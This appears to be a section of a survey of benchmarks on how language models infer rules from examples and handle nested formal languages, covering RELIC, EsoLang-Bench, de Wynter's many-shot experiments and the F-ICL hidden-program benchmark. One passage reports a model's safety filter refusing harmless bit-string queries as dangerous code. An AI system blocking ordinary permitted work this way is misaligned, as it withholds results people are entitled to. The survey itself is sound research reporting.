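### Other tests of depth and complexity

As in RoboGrid, models tested in *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) start well and then fail as the structure grows. They had to decide whether a randomly generated grammar could produce a given string of symbols. The 200 grammars had up to several hundred rules, and the strings had up to 50 symbols. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 59.2% for o4-mini and 53.9% for GPT-4.1.

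Models could do the task properly with small grammars and short strings. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, correctly derived a five-symbol string by applying one recursive rule three times in a row. Accuracy fell quickly as strings got longer, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. No model did better than chance on the largest grammars.

Standard parsing algorithms take time proportional to the size of the grammar and the cube of the string's length, so a string of 50 symbols needs about 125 times as much work as one of 10. The models' reasoning instead peaked at around a tenth of the permitted length and then became shorter as the strings grew. GPT-5's classification of the GPT-4.1 models' written reasoning showed a shift from deriving the string to guessing from superficial features. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting".

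RELIC includes no demonstrations because its invalid strings are random sequences of symbols. Labelled examples might reveal which symbols tend to occur together in valid strings, and a model could use that to score better without applying the grammar. Fine-tuning two small Gemma 3 models on labelled strings produced no significant improvement, which suggests that the models were not failing because they misunderstood the task.

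*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) varies the kind of memory a task requires. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the machine needed to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed amount of memory. Context-free languages, which include matched brackets, need a stack, where the last item stored is the first removed. Context-sensitive languages need a work tape whose length is limited by the input, and the top level needs an unlimited tape. In one of the 115 tasks, the model simulates a machine that checks whether "abba" is a palindrome, and reports the number of steps, the final state and the number of marks of each kind. An answer counts only if every part is correct.

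These are the zero-shot accuracies of three of the twelve models. "Deterministic" means that the machine never has to choose between possible next steps.

| Level | o3 | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3% | 41.7% | 5.8% |
| Context-free, deterministic | 20.7% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Context-free, nondeterministic | 28.6% | 19.0% | 21.9% |
| Context-sensitive | 25.0% | 14.3% | 9.1% |
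| Unrestricted | 21.7% | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Dong and colleagues describe performance as strictly stratified by the hierarchy. Qwen3-235B's scores fit that description, but o3 did better on context-sensitive tasks than on deterministic context-free ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst on the regular tasks, which are supposed to be the easiest. Each level has fewer than 30 tasks, so a single task can shift a score by three points or more. Scores decline more clearly with longer inputs than from level to level.

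The error analysis is more relevant to demonstrations. A language model rated the failed answers and generally gave higher marks for understanding the terminology than for applying the rules. DeepSeek-V3.1 also seems unreliable, since it solved 12.5% of the tasks on an average attempt but 39.1% at least once in 32 attempts. If a model knows the rules but makes mistakes applying them, a demonstration that conveys the rules again adds little.

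An experiment in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) more cleanly separates performing a single step from completing a chain of steps. Each prompt lists one-line Python functions that call one another, and the model must give the value of the outermost. Eleven open-weight models answered 88% to 100% of the questions correctly with one function to evaluate, but at most 15% with eight. The experimenters then split the chain, asking for the innermost value first and inserting it before the next question. With eight functions, this raised the accuracy of eight models to between 43% and 99%. Those models could perform the individual steps but usually could not complete all eight in one answer. The other three models, all from the OLMo-2 family, stayed at 4% to 6%.

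Models also have trouble with deep nesting in familiar languages. *Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this difficulty across 15 open models of very different sizes writing JSON and XML, two of the most common data formats on the web.

### Where examples have helped, and where they haven't

The closest parallel to RoboGrid's few-shot test is *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), which tests newer models on stranger languages. It uses five languages that their inventors deliberately made awkward. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a strip of memory cells and change them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The prompts contained full documentation, and the few-shot version added three solved programs that showed loops, arithmetic, and input and output. Five models each attempted 80 problems per language.

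Sharma and Chopra report that the three examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.505). The scores in their table imply a smaller gain of 0.25 points, from 26 solved problems out of 2,000 without examples to 31 with them. Most of that gain came from GPT-5.4, which went from two solved problems to seven in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in two dimensions across a grid.

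The top models solved all 80 problems in Python, so they knew the algorithms. But with scores this close to zero, the test could easily miss a modest benefit from examples. The benchmark gives no partial credit, so an example could correct several mistakes in a program without raising the score if one remaining mistake still made it fail.

Examples helped more where the new language resembled a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite Michael Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a terse relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra argue that the examples let a model reuse its knowledge of Python, whereas nothing in Python corresponds to a Brainfuck program. This is consistent with the idea that a demonstration can teach a model new words for a skill it already has.

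How much examples help probably also depends on how complete the rest of the prompt is. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) describes earlier attempts to have models translate into Kalamang, an Indonesian language with almost no written texts, using a grammar book, a dictionary and sample translations. The sample translations helped far more than the grammar book. A grammar book describes a language in prose and leaves much to interpretation, so examples can fill gaps.

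In their own experiments, the prompt instead contained a complete formal grammar linking two invented languages. Without sample translations, GPT-5 translated the shortest sentences almost perfectly when the grammars were smallest. Accuracy fell as the grammars grew and as the sentences, which could contain nested clauses, got longer. Changing the word order between the languages made almost no difference, and the most common errors were wrong, invented or untranslated words. So a model can lose accuracy on longer and more deeply nested input because it looks up more words incorrectly, even if it handles the structure well.

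Demonstrations can also help models handle nested input, at least in English. In a sentence with several clauses inside one another, each verb has to agree with its own subject, which may be many words away. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews experiments in which earlier models, given no prompt, scored near perfectly on short nested sentences and below chance on long ones. In a later test of two versions of Chinchilla, a model from Google DeepMind, eight demonstrations significantly improved both, and the larger version outperformed people on almost all the nested structures. These models were already familiar with English grammar, so the examples may mainly have shown them which skill to apply.

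### Newer models with tools

Li and colleagues tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.2, and a model that scores low when it writes a single answer can do better when it can test and revise its program. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the problems from four of the EsoLang-Bench languages. The agents could run their programs, read the errors and submit up to three answers, and their prompts contained no solved examples. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 Whitespace problems, after solving none of them when it was limited to a single answer.

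For Brainfuck, both agents usually wrote Python programs that generated the code, which let them track the memory cells with Python's named variables and functions. When the experimenters prohibited this, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's from 64 to 27. Running and correcting code was therefore useful, but much of the agents' success came from using Python to manage the memory cells.

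Sharma and colleagues then tried to pass the method on to three weaker agents. They first added written advice to use a generator, build reusable parts and test them. In a further condition, they also supplied a small library of working Python helpers, without any solved problems. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and working helpers |
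|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The advice described the whole procedure but hardly changed the scores. The helper code carried out parts of the procedure, and two of the three agents could then do the rest. The third, Haiku 4.5, had the same code but could not assemble it into working solutions.

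## Classifying strings with up to 100 examples

RoboGrid's demonstrations only supplemented a complete grammar. Examples may matter more when they are the model's only source for the rule. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) included some prompts that conveyed the rule only through examples, as part of a large experiment with up to 100 demonstrations per prompt. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used hundreds or thousands of demonstrations on tasks that included parity.

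A short prompt without a stated rule might look like this (the strings are invented):

```
0010: 0
0110: 1
10001: 0
1010:
```

The intended rule is parity, which labels a string 1 if it has an even number of zeros. The last string has two zeros, so its label should be 1. But the three demonstrations also fit a different rule, which labels a string 1 if it contains "11". Under that rule, the answer is 0. A model needs more examples to eliminate the wrong rule.

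de Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE on nine tasks, collecting about 1.89 million predictions per model. The prompts contained 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 demonstrations. Eight of the tasks have yes-or-no answers in equal numbers, so guessing gives 50%. In the ninth, the model works out the balance left in a vending machine. de Wynter also gave 5% of the strings the wrong label, to guard against memorised answers, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score about 95%.

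### Tasks as machines

de Wynter classifies the tasks by the simplest abstract machine, or automaton, that can solve them. A finite-state automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Parity needs two states:

| Current state | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of zeros | Odd | Even |
| Odd number of zeros | Even | Odd |

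The machine starts in the even state. On the string 1010 it passes through even, odd, odd and even, so the label is 1. A longer string takes more steps but the same amount of memory.

In the reversal task, the input has two parts separated by a hash sign, and the model must decide whether the right part is the left part backwards. The left part can be arbitrarily long, so a fixed number of states isn't enough. A pushdown automaton adds a stack to solve this. Given `ab#ba`, it stores `a` and then `b`. After the hash sign, it compares each new symbol with the top of the stack and removes the stored symbol if they match. The answer is yes if the stack and the input run out together. To keep natural language out of the task, de Wynter built the actual strings from odd pieces such as `gfx` and `ltintprk`. In another pushdown task, the model gets a starting string, a list of stack operations and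 a final string, and must decide whether the operations turn the starting string into the final one.

These classes do not separate tasks with local rules from tasks that need global procedures. Pattern matching, which asks whether a string contains `abcabb`, is a finite-state task like parity. But six neighbouring letters can establish a "yes" in pattern matching, whereas parity depends on every digit.

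### Accuracy with few and many demonstrations

The paper tabulates the best and worst settings for each task rather than a full curve. The accuracies in the table below are averages over the models, with the number of demonstrations in brackets. The nonsense instructions replace the task description with random sentences. The last column gives the best of three simple classifiers, which de Wynter trained on 2,000 labelled strings.

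| Task | Lowest | Highest | Highest with nonsense instructions | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 16% (2) | 80% (100) | 80% (100) | 95% |
| Pattern matching | 24% (5) | 94% (50) | 92% (50) | 87% |
| Reversal | 20% (2) | 61% (100) | 51% (100) | 72% |
| Stack operations | 20% (2) | 73% (50) | 56% (100) | 72% |

Average accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 demonstrations in seven of the nine tasks. The other two, both vending-machine tasks, peaked at 10 and 5. The highest averages for reversal and stack operations exclude Mixtral, which ran out of tokens.

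The lowest and highest scores usually come from different kinds of prompt, so demonstrations alone do not explain the difference. A direct comparison is possible on one maze task, in which the model must decide whether a given list of moves closes a gap of at most three moves in the maze's path. With labelled examples and no instructions, average accuracy rose from 9% with two demonstrations to 77% with 100, the highest for any prompt on this task, including those that explained it.

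The simple classifiers beat the models' best average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tried them: parity, reversal and checking a vending machine's balance. But the classifiers had at least 20 times as many examples, and the best individual model beat them on every task except parity.

The classifier, a small neural network, surprisingly reached the 95% ceiling on parity. Networks usually have great difficulty learning parity from random strings, but de Wynter's strings were not uniformly random, because an automaton generated them with unequal probabilities. They may therefore contain an easier clue than the number of zeros. If so, the language models' 80% could partly reflect the same clue, which would make that score weak evidence that they were counting.

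de Wynter also emphasises that related tasks differed by up to 31 points. The comparison is between pattern matching, at 94%, and checking a complete path through a maze, at 63%. Both are finite-state tasks, but they have little else in common. A pattern-matching string averages 40 characters, while a maze takes more than 400 and requires the model to read a two-dimensional drawing as text. The gap shows that the type of automaton is a poor guide to difficulty for a language model. It doesn't show that a model can learn one of two nearly identical procedures and not the other.

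### Separating the rule from the format

Scores of 16% or 20% on yes-or-no questions fall far below chance because de Wynter counts any answer in the wrong format as an error, and two bare examples often failed to establish the format. Some of the improvement with more examples must therefore come from models learning to write a single 0 or 1.

The next table summarises the trends for each kind of prompt, averaged over tasks and models. The trends are the slopes of straight lines that de Wynter fitted to the scores. They appear to give the change in score for each step up in the number of demonstrations, where going from 10 to 20 is one step and so is going from 50 to 100. The last column gives the change for each step towards test strings less like the demonstrations.

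| Prompt | States the rule? | Points per step, more demonstrations | Points per step, less familiar strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | No | +8.3 | −0.4 |
| Nonsense instructions | No | +11 | −0.2 |
| Description | Yes | +4.4 | −0.5 |
| Description and program code | Yes | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Instructions revised by the model | Yes | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| Worked steps | Yes | +3.3 | −1.4 |

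Demonstrations helped most where the prompt didn't state the rule. Those prompts also gave the least guidance about format, so the table alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from demonstrating the rule and how much from demonstrating the format.

An experiment with GPT-4o comes closer to doing so. de Wynter assigned random labels to both the demonstrations and the test strings, which left no rule to learn. With labelled examples only, accuracy still rose by 7.7 points per step, compared with 12.7 points when the labels followed the rule. Roughly three-fifths of GPT-4o's gain therefore probably came from format. Format cannot explain the other 5 points per step, which add up to about 25 points between two and 100 demonstrations. When the prompt described the rule, GPT-4o gained only 1.5 points per step from correctly labelled demonstrations and 0.1 from randomly labelled ones.

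de Wynter also recalculated the results for all four models without the unreadable answers. The average gain fell only from 5.4 to 4.7 points per step. So more examples do help a model when the rule is missing from its prompt, even after allowing for format. This is compatible with RoboGrid's flat few-shot curve, since those prompts did state the rules.

The choice of examples also mattered. GPT-4o normally received the same demonstrations with every query. When de Wynter drew a new random set for each query, the model's average accuracy when given only labelled examples fell from 47% to 29%. A model that had inferred the rule should not depend so heavily on which correct examples it was given, although some sets may identify the rule better than others.

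### When nonsense works as well as instructions

The nonsense instructions contained sentences such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus" and were followed by ordinary labelled examples. Models given these prompts scored very low at first, but with enough demonstrations they came within three points of the best average on parity, pattern matching, the maze with a gap and the vending-machine check.

de Wynter offers a mathematical reason. Let y be the answer to the query, p the instruction and e₁ to eₙ the demonstrations. If these pieces of evidence are independent given the answer, then, leaving out a factor for the query itself,

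Pr(y | p, e₁, …, eₙ) ∝ Pr(y) · Pr(p | y) · Pr(e₁ | y) · … · Pr(eₙ | y)

The instruction and each demonstration supply one factor each. With 100 demonstrations, the instruction should therefore hardly matter, but only if it carries about as much weight as a single demonstration. In principle, a clear statement of the rule could outweigh any number of examples.

de Wynter uses this framework to argue that in-context learning is learning in a formal sense. The standard is "probably approximately correct" learning, which requires a learner to have a high probability of reaching a low error rate after seeing enough examples. The definition doesn't restrict how the learner does this, so it leaves open whether a model has acquired a procedure or found a useful shortcut. Earlier training was in any case essential. A network with random initial weights scored zero on all five tasks de Wynter tried,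 whatever the number of demonstrations.

The claim that nonsense works as well as real instructions is weakest for the tasks that need a stack. On reversal, the nonsense prompts never got above 51%, which is no better than guessing, so the models apparently learned little or nothing of the reversal procedure from 100 labelled strings. Prompts with a stated rule and worked steps reached 61%. On stack operations, the corresponding figures were 56% and 73%. De Wynter counts the stack result as a match because the gap is within the variation between models, but that criterion is easier to meet the more the models disagree.

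On parity, by contrast, the best average was 80% whether or not the prompt included a meaningful instruction. Telling a model to count zeros is of limited use if it can't count them reliably. Except in the worked-steps prompts, de Wynter also limited each answer to three tokens, which left no room for a running count. Other experiments on parity have taught models to keep one using explicit steps.

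### Strings unlike the demonstrations

An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ from the demonstrations in a chosen respect. de Wynter's demonstrations came from automata that chose each next symbol with certain probabilities. For the tests, de Wynter changed these probabilities by up to 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85, while the rule stayed the same. The effect on the strings depended on the task:

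| Task | Average length, familiar strings | Average length, least familiar strings |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 18 characters | 17 characters |
| Pattern matching | 40 | 179 |
| Reversal | 86 | 567 |
| Stack operations | 97 | 263 |

Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.6 points per step, or between 2 and 3 points over the whole range. This average probably understates the problem, because models that score near chance have little accuracy to lose. Accuracy on reversal, where the strings grew most, fell by 1.7 points per step, or about 7 in total. The parity test doesn't measure how well models handle longer strings, because its strings stayed the same length.

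Prompts with worked steps were the most brittle, losing about 6 points over the range on average and about 11 with GPT-4o, the most sensitive model. De Wynter argues that a model writing out steps adapts too closely to the examples it has seen and picks up incidental features along with the rule.

The output limit is a simpler possible explanation for at least one task. Models could write at most 1,024 tokens in response to these prompts. The sample solution for pattern matching goes through the string letter by letter, recording each letter and the match so far, which takes roughly 20 tokens per letter. At that rate, a model would run out of space after about 50 letters. The familiar strings average 40 letters and would often fit, but a string of 179 letters would need more than 3,000 tokens. A solution that breaks off before its last line contains no answer and counts as wrong.

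Two results support this explanation. Worked steps with five demonstrations produced the lowest average on pattern matching, 24%, although models nearly solved that task with other prompts. When de Wynter excluded unreadable answers, the brittleness specific to worked steps became hard to detect. Some of that brittleness may still reflect overreliance on the examples, but the experiment doesn't establish how much.

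de Wynter left out reasoning models because an experimenter can't control their built-in chain of thought. de Wynter expects them to improve on these results but remain inconsistent across tasks. The reasoning models that Petty and colleagues tested in *RELIC* had the grammar in the prompt and no demonstrations, so their failure on large grammars says little about whether they could infer a rule from 100 examples.

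### The same strings as training data

Examples can teach a model a language either in a prompt or through fine-tuning, which uses them to change the model's weights. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, using between one and 1,024 strings from an artificial language, limited by what fitted in each model's prompt.

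The strings had no labels, and the models received no instructions. Ghosh and colleagues tested what a model had learned by checking whether it assigned a higher probability to new valid strings than to versions with one symbol added, removed or replaced. Their score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Answer format could not affect the result because the models never had to write an answer.

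In-context scores rose with more examples, but fine-tuning did better in most models. Every fine-tuned model eventually exceeded 0.99, typically with several hundred strings. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Newer and larger models weren't always better. Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 12-billion-parameter one. In-context learning also depended heavily on which symbols the strings used. Qwen2.5-7B did worst when the same grammar used tokens that had barely appeared in its pretraining data.

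The language is less like nested code than the term "context-free grammar" suggests. These are some of the rules from the grammar that Ghosh and colleagues print:

```
A19 → A18 A16       or   A16 A18 A17
A16 → A14 A15       or   A15 A14
A14 → A11 A10 A12   or   A10 A11 A12
A10 → 3 1           or   1 2 3
```

Every rule produces only symbols with lower numbers, so no rule can contain itself. Unlike RoboGrid's grammars, this one has a fixed number of levels, and its strings are all between 30 and 72 digits long. It can produce billions of strings, but only finitely many, so a finite-state automaton could in principle recognise them all, although it might need very many states. The experiment therefore tests whether a model picks up a hierarchy, but not whether it can continue a recursive procedure to new depths.

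A model may not need to learn the whole hierarchy to get a high score. In this grammar, 9 8 7 is a valid group of digits. Changing the middle digit to 2 gives 9 2 7, and no valid string contains a 9 followed by a 2. A model that knew only which digits can stand next to each other would detect many of the invalid strings.

For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five grammar rules after the model had learned the original language. Fine-tuning and in-context learning performed about equally well, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. This supports the view that what a model gains from examples is tied to inputs like those it saw. But the test is harsher than de Wynter's, because the correct rules changed. A model that had learned the original grammar perfectly could reasonably reject many strings from the new one, so poor scores on the more distant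 languages don't show that either method failed to learn the original procedure.

### Neighbouring symbols and hidden parities

Earlier experiments with small transformers indicate more directly how a network can use example strings. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, trained transformers from scratch on prompts that each contained 10 to 20 strings from a different random finite-state automaton with up to 12 states. The network had to predict the next symbol in a language it had never seen from these strings.

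With 2,500 training prompts, a transformer chose a permissible next symbol 92.6% of the time, but its predictions were closer to those of a simple counting method than to those of the true automaton. The counting method looks at the last one or two symbols, counts what followed them earlier in the prompt, and combines the counts with learned weights. Akyürek and colleagues measured the distance between sets of predicted probabilities on a scale from 0, for identical predictions, to 1. The transformer was 0.16 away from the counting method and 0.36 away from the automaton. A largely local method can therefore do well on a task that seems to require inferring an automaton. However, the transformer may not rely on counting alone, because its internal activity contained some information about the automaton's state.

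Such counts are useless for parity, and transformers trained from scratch did much worse on it in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2024). The paper used a harder form of parity than de Wynter's. Each prompt had its own hidden subset of positions, and the label showed whether the number of ones in those positions was odd. A 20-bit string has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible subsets. Each random labelled example rules out about half of the remaining subsets, so a few more than 20 examples usually identify the hidden one. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, can find it. With prompts of 140 examples, the transformers' accuracy remained at about 50%.

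Bhattamishra and colleagues trained and tested the transformers on prompts that began with a "teaching sequence", the shortest set of examples that fits only one of the possible rules. For parities with only a few relevant positions, the networks labelled the strings that followed almost perfectly. They could therefore apply a parity rule once the examples had singled it out, even though they had failed to work out such a rule from a much larger set of random examples.

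Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested existing language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on new yes-or-no rules for classifying strings of bits. The models performed about as well as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar example. That method can do well when similar strings usually share a label, but they don't for parity over a whole string.

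## Inferring a hidden program from inputs and outputs

When a model still makes mistakes after eight examples, it may be slow to learn from them, or the examples may not determine the answer. Counting the possible rules shows which is true for hidden parities, but most tasks don't allow this calculation. The gains that de Wynter measured up to 50 or 100 demonstrations therefore don't show how many a perfect learner would have needed. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) introduces a benchmark, F-ICL, that makes the calculation possible. The model sees inputs and outputs of a hidden program and must predict the program's output for a new input.

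### A machine with five instructions

The hidden programs run on a machine named F. It has a tape, which is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, and a head that stands over one cell at a time.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` | Move the head one cell left |
| `>` | Move the head one cell right |
| `+` | Flip the bit under the head |
| `[` | If the bit under the head is 0, jump past the matching `]` |
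| `]` | If the bit under the head is 1, jump back to just after the matching `[` |

The head starts on the first bit of the input, the rest of the input lies to its right, and every other cell holds 0. When the program ends, its output is the contents of all the cells the head visited. Given the input 10, the program `>+<` moves right, flips the 0 to a 1 and moves back. The head has visited two cells, so the output is 11.

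The two brackets form a loop. The program `[+>]` flips a 1 to 0, moves right, and repeats this until it reaches a 0, so it erases all the ones at the start of the input. With unlimited tape and time, F could carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, but the benchmark limits it to 128 cells and 1,024 steps.

There are about 1.5 billion strings of up to 13 instructions, but most have unmatched brackets. Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs and recorded what each one does to inputs of up to eight bits.

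### How examples remove candidates

When several programs fit the examples, F-ICL favours the shorter ones. A program p with L instructions has the weight

w(p) = 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ = (L + 1) · log₂ 6, rounded up.

Here ℓ is the program's length in bits, rounded up. The five instructions and an end mark make six symbols, so each symbol takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits. A program with one instruction takes 6 bits and has a weight of 1/64. The weight is 1/256 with two instructions and 1/2,048 with three.

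Each example removes every program that would have produced a different output. The probability of an answer s to a query x is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs with that answer:

P(s | x, examples) = (weight of remaining programs that output s for x) / (weight of all remaining programs)

This is the posterior, the set of probabilities that a learner should hold after seeing the examples if it started from these weights.

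Suppose there are only three candidates, `<`, `>` and `>+`, and the prompt contains two examples and a query:

```
0 -> 00
1 -> 10
11 ->
```

The three programs behave as follows:

| Program | Weight | Output for 0 | Output for 1 | Output for 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<` | 1/64 | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| `>` | 1/64 | 00 | 10 | 11 |
| `>+` | 1/256 | 01 | 11 | 10 |

Before any examples, the weights are in the ratio 4 : 4 : 1. The first example removes `>+`, which would have turned 0 into 01. It can't separate the other two, because both turn 0 into 00. The second example removes `<`. The probabilities of the three possible answers to the query therefore change like this:

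| Examples seen | 01 | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 0 → 00 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0 → 00 and 1 → 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

F-ICL does the same calculation with far more programs. It also corrects for the machine's bias toward zeros in the outputs, which its blank cells cause. Ozelim and Zenil added a mirrored version of every program, which swaps 0 and 1 in both the input and the output, and a mirrored version of every task.

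### Learning curves

Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 configurations of language models, from open models with 0.8 billion weights to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Each configuration attempted 120 tasks with zero to eight examples. The hidden programs had at most six instructions. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that each line shows the output of a fixed hidden program and asked for a bit string with no explanation.

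The ideal predictor, which gives the most probable answer under the posterior, was right 98% of the time after four examples and 100% after five. The models averaged 62% accuracy after eight. On tasks it solved, the typical model needed about two and a half times as many examples as the ideal predictor.

The ideal predictor succeeded partly because Ozelim and Zenil kept only tasks it could solve by the last example. The examples therefore always contained enough information for a learner that knew the machine, so the models' errors can't be attributed to uninformative examples. The 62% is an average that includes very small models and heavily compressed copies of larger ones, one of which scored 7%, so it is not an upper limit for language models.

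Three systems tied for the best result, solving 110 of 120 tasks (92%). They were the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, Grok 4.5, and Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 answering the queries it refused. Fable 5 on its own scored 89%, but most of its failures came from a safety filter that misclassified harmless bit strings as dangerous code. With eight examples, the filter blocked 12 of the 120 queries, and Fable 5 answered 99% of the other 108 correctly.

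Models averaged 69% accuracy on tasks that the ideal predictor can solve without examples and 53% on those for which it needs one, but stayed between 53% and 58% on those that need more. If they learned in the same way as the ideal predictor but more slowly, their accuracy should have fallen steadily as tasks required more examples. The number of examples needed, the length of the program and the initial probability of the right answer together explained only 13% of the variation in difficulty between tasks. It mattered more whether the right answer was also the most common output among the examples. Models averaged 68% when it was and 59% when it was not.

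### Copied outputs

The wrong answers also suggest that models were copying. Across the 42 commercial and hosted configurations with complete records, 41% of wrong answers exactly repeated an output from the examples. With eight examples the share was 70%, and models tended to repeat the most recent output. Nearly half of all wrong answers (46%) had the wrong length. Only 2.8% matched what the ideal predictor would have answered at that point, so models were rarely wrong because they had sensibly preferred a simpler program.

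Some of these matches must be accidental, because the outputs are short strings and each new example adds another that a wrong answer could match. In all but six of the benchmark's 120 tasks, the right answer is among the example outputs, so a model could often be right by picking a suitable one to repeat. Its accuracy would then overstate how often it had inferred the program. On the six tasks where copying can't work, models averaged 42%, which was their worst result but shows that they sometimes construct an output they haven't seen.

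Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying and following the rule always give different answers. Their prompts define endings for made-up words and show three of the four possible combinations. This is a similar prompt with other invented words:

```
red = -ta, blue = -mo, one = -su, two = -vi
red one fip = fip-ta-su
red two gol = gol-ta-vi
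blue one nef = nef-mo-su
blue two rab =
```

The definitions give `rab-mo-vi`, while a model that reuses the endings from the other "blue" word would write `rab-mo-su`. Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers in 17 models. Six clearly preferred the copied form, eight clearly preferred the correct form, and three had no clear preference. Model size did not determine the preference, since the older Pythia-12B copied the endings while the newer, smaller Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B followed the definitions.

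A further experiment suggests that copying does not simply mask a skill the model already has. Yang and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty on the internal connections that favoured the copied ending. The connections stopped attending to that ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Training on documents that defined endings and then required them did produce the correct form. If the same holds for F-ICL, telling a model not to copy would help little when it has found no program to use instead.

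### Solutions that models lose again

Adding an example sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Across 98 complete runs, Ozelim and Zenil counted 13,702 changes from wrong to right and 6,545 from right to wrong. In 24% of the cases where a model had solved a task at some point, its answer after all eight examples was wrong.

Even an ideal learner can temporarily switch from a right answer to a wrong one as it sees more examples. Ozelim and Zenil illustrate this with three hypotheses. The true one has a probability of 20%. A false one with 50% gives the same answer to the query, and another false one with 30% gives a different answer, so the right answer starts at 70%. If the next example rules out the first false hypothesis, the true one rises to 40% and the remaining false one to 60%, so the best guess is now wrong. A later example that rules out the remaining false hypothesis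 restores the right answer.

The ideal predictor had 46 such reversals and 406 gains. All the reversals came with the first or second example, and it had recovered from each by the last example. These counts come from a larger set of 480 tasks, so the totals aren't comparable with the models' totals. The pattern still differs, because the models also lost solutions later and often did not recover them.

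A model that has found the right program should keep using it when a new example fits, so many of the lost solutions were probably never inferred. For example, a model that repeats the latest output will be right for some sets of examples and wrong for others. Llama 3.1 8B's results on GSM8K looked similar, since demonstrations introduced about as many errors as they corrected. Weak models do not explain all the losses in F-ICL, since the number of losses was unrelated to accuracy.

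The mirrored tasks provide another check that does not depend on the ideal predictor. If a model applies rules about bits, swapping every 0 and 1 in the prompt should swap every 0 and 1 in its answer. The median model's answers did this only 52% of the time. A model that treats the strings as binary numbers might fail for a legitimate reason, because swapping the digits changes which arithmetic rules look simple.

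### Accurate answers with the wrong probabilities

Ozelim and Zenil also compared the probabilities that models assign to possible outputs with the posterior. A model can answer correctly even when its probabilities are far from the posterior. In the toy case, the posterior gives 01 and 11 a probability of 50% each after the first example. A model that gives 11 a probability of 99% at that point answers correctly, but the example doesn't justify a probability that high. After the second example, the posterior probability of 11 is 100%, so a model that gives it only 58% still answers correctly, but its probability is too low.

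That second kind of mismatch was common. After eight examples, models gave the right answer an average probability of 58%, compared with 99.9% under the posterior. In 69 of 81 runs, the model was further from the posterior after one example than with no examples. Ozelim and Zenil attribute this to models committing too strongly to a single example. Yet after one example, the models' probabilities were on average more spread out than the posterior's, with an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 1.46 bits compared with 0.93. Some models may instead have updated too little while the posterior changed a lot.

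The headline score combines these results with a second type of task, in which the prompt reveals an output bit by bit. At each point, the model gives probabilities for a 0, a 1 or the end of the output. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the posterior, and 0 is the worst possible score. Choosing among the three options at random would score 0.5. Of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 answered 86% of the hidden-program tasks correctly but scored 0.33, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with this score across models.

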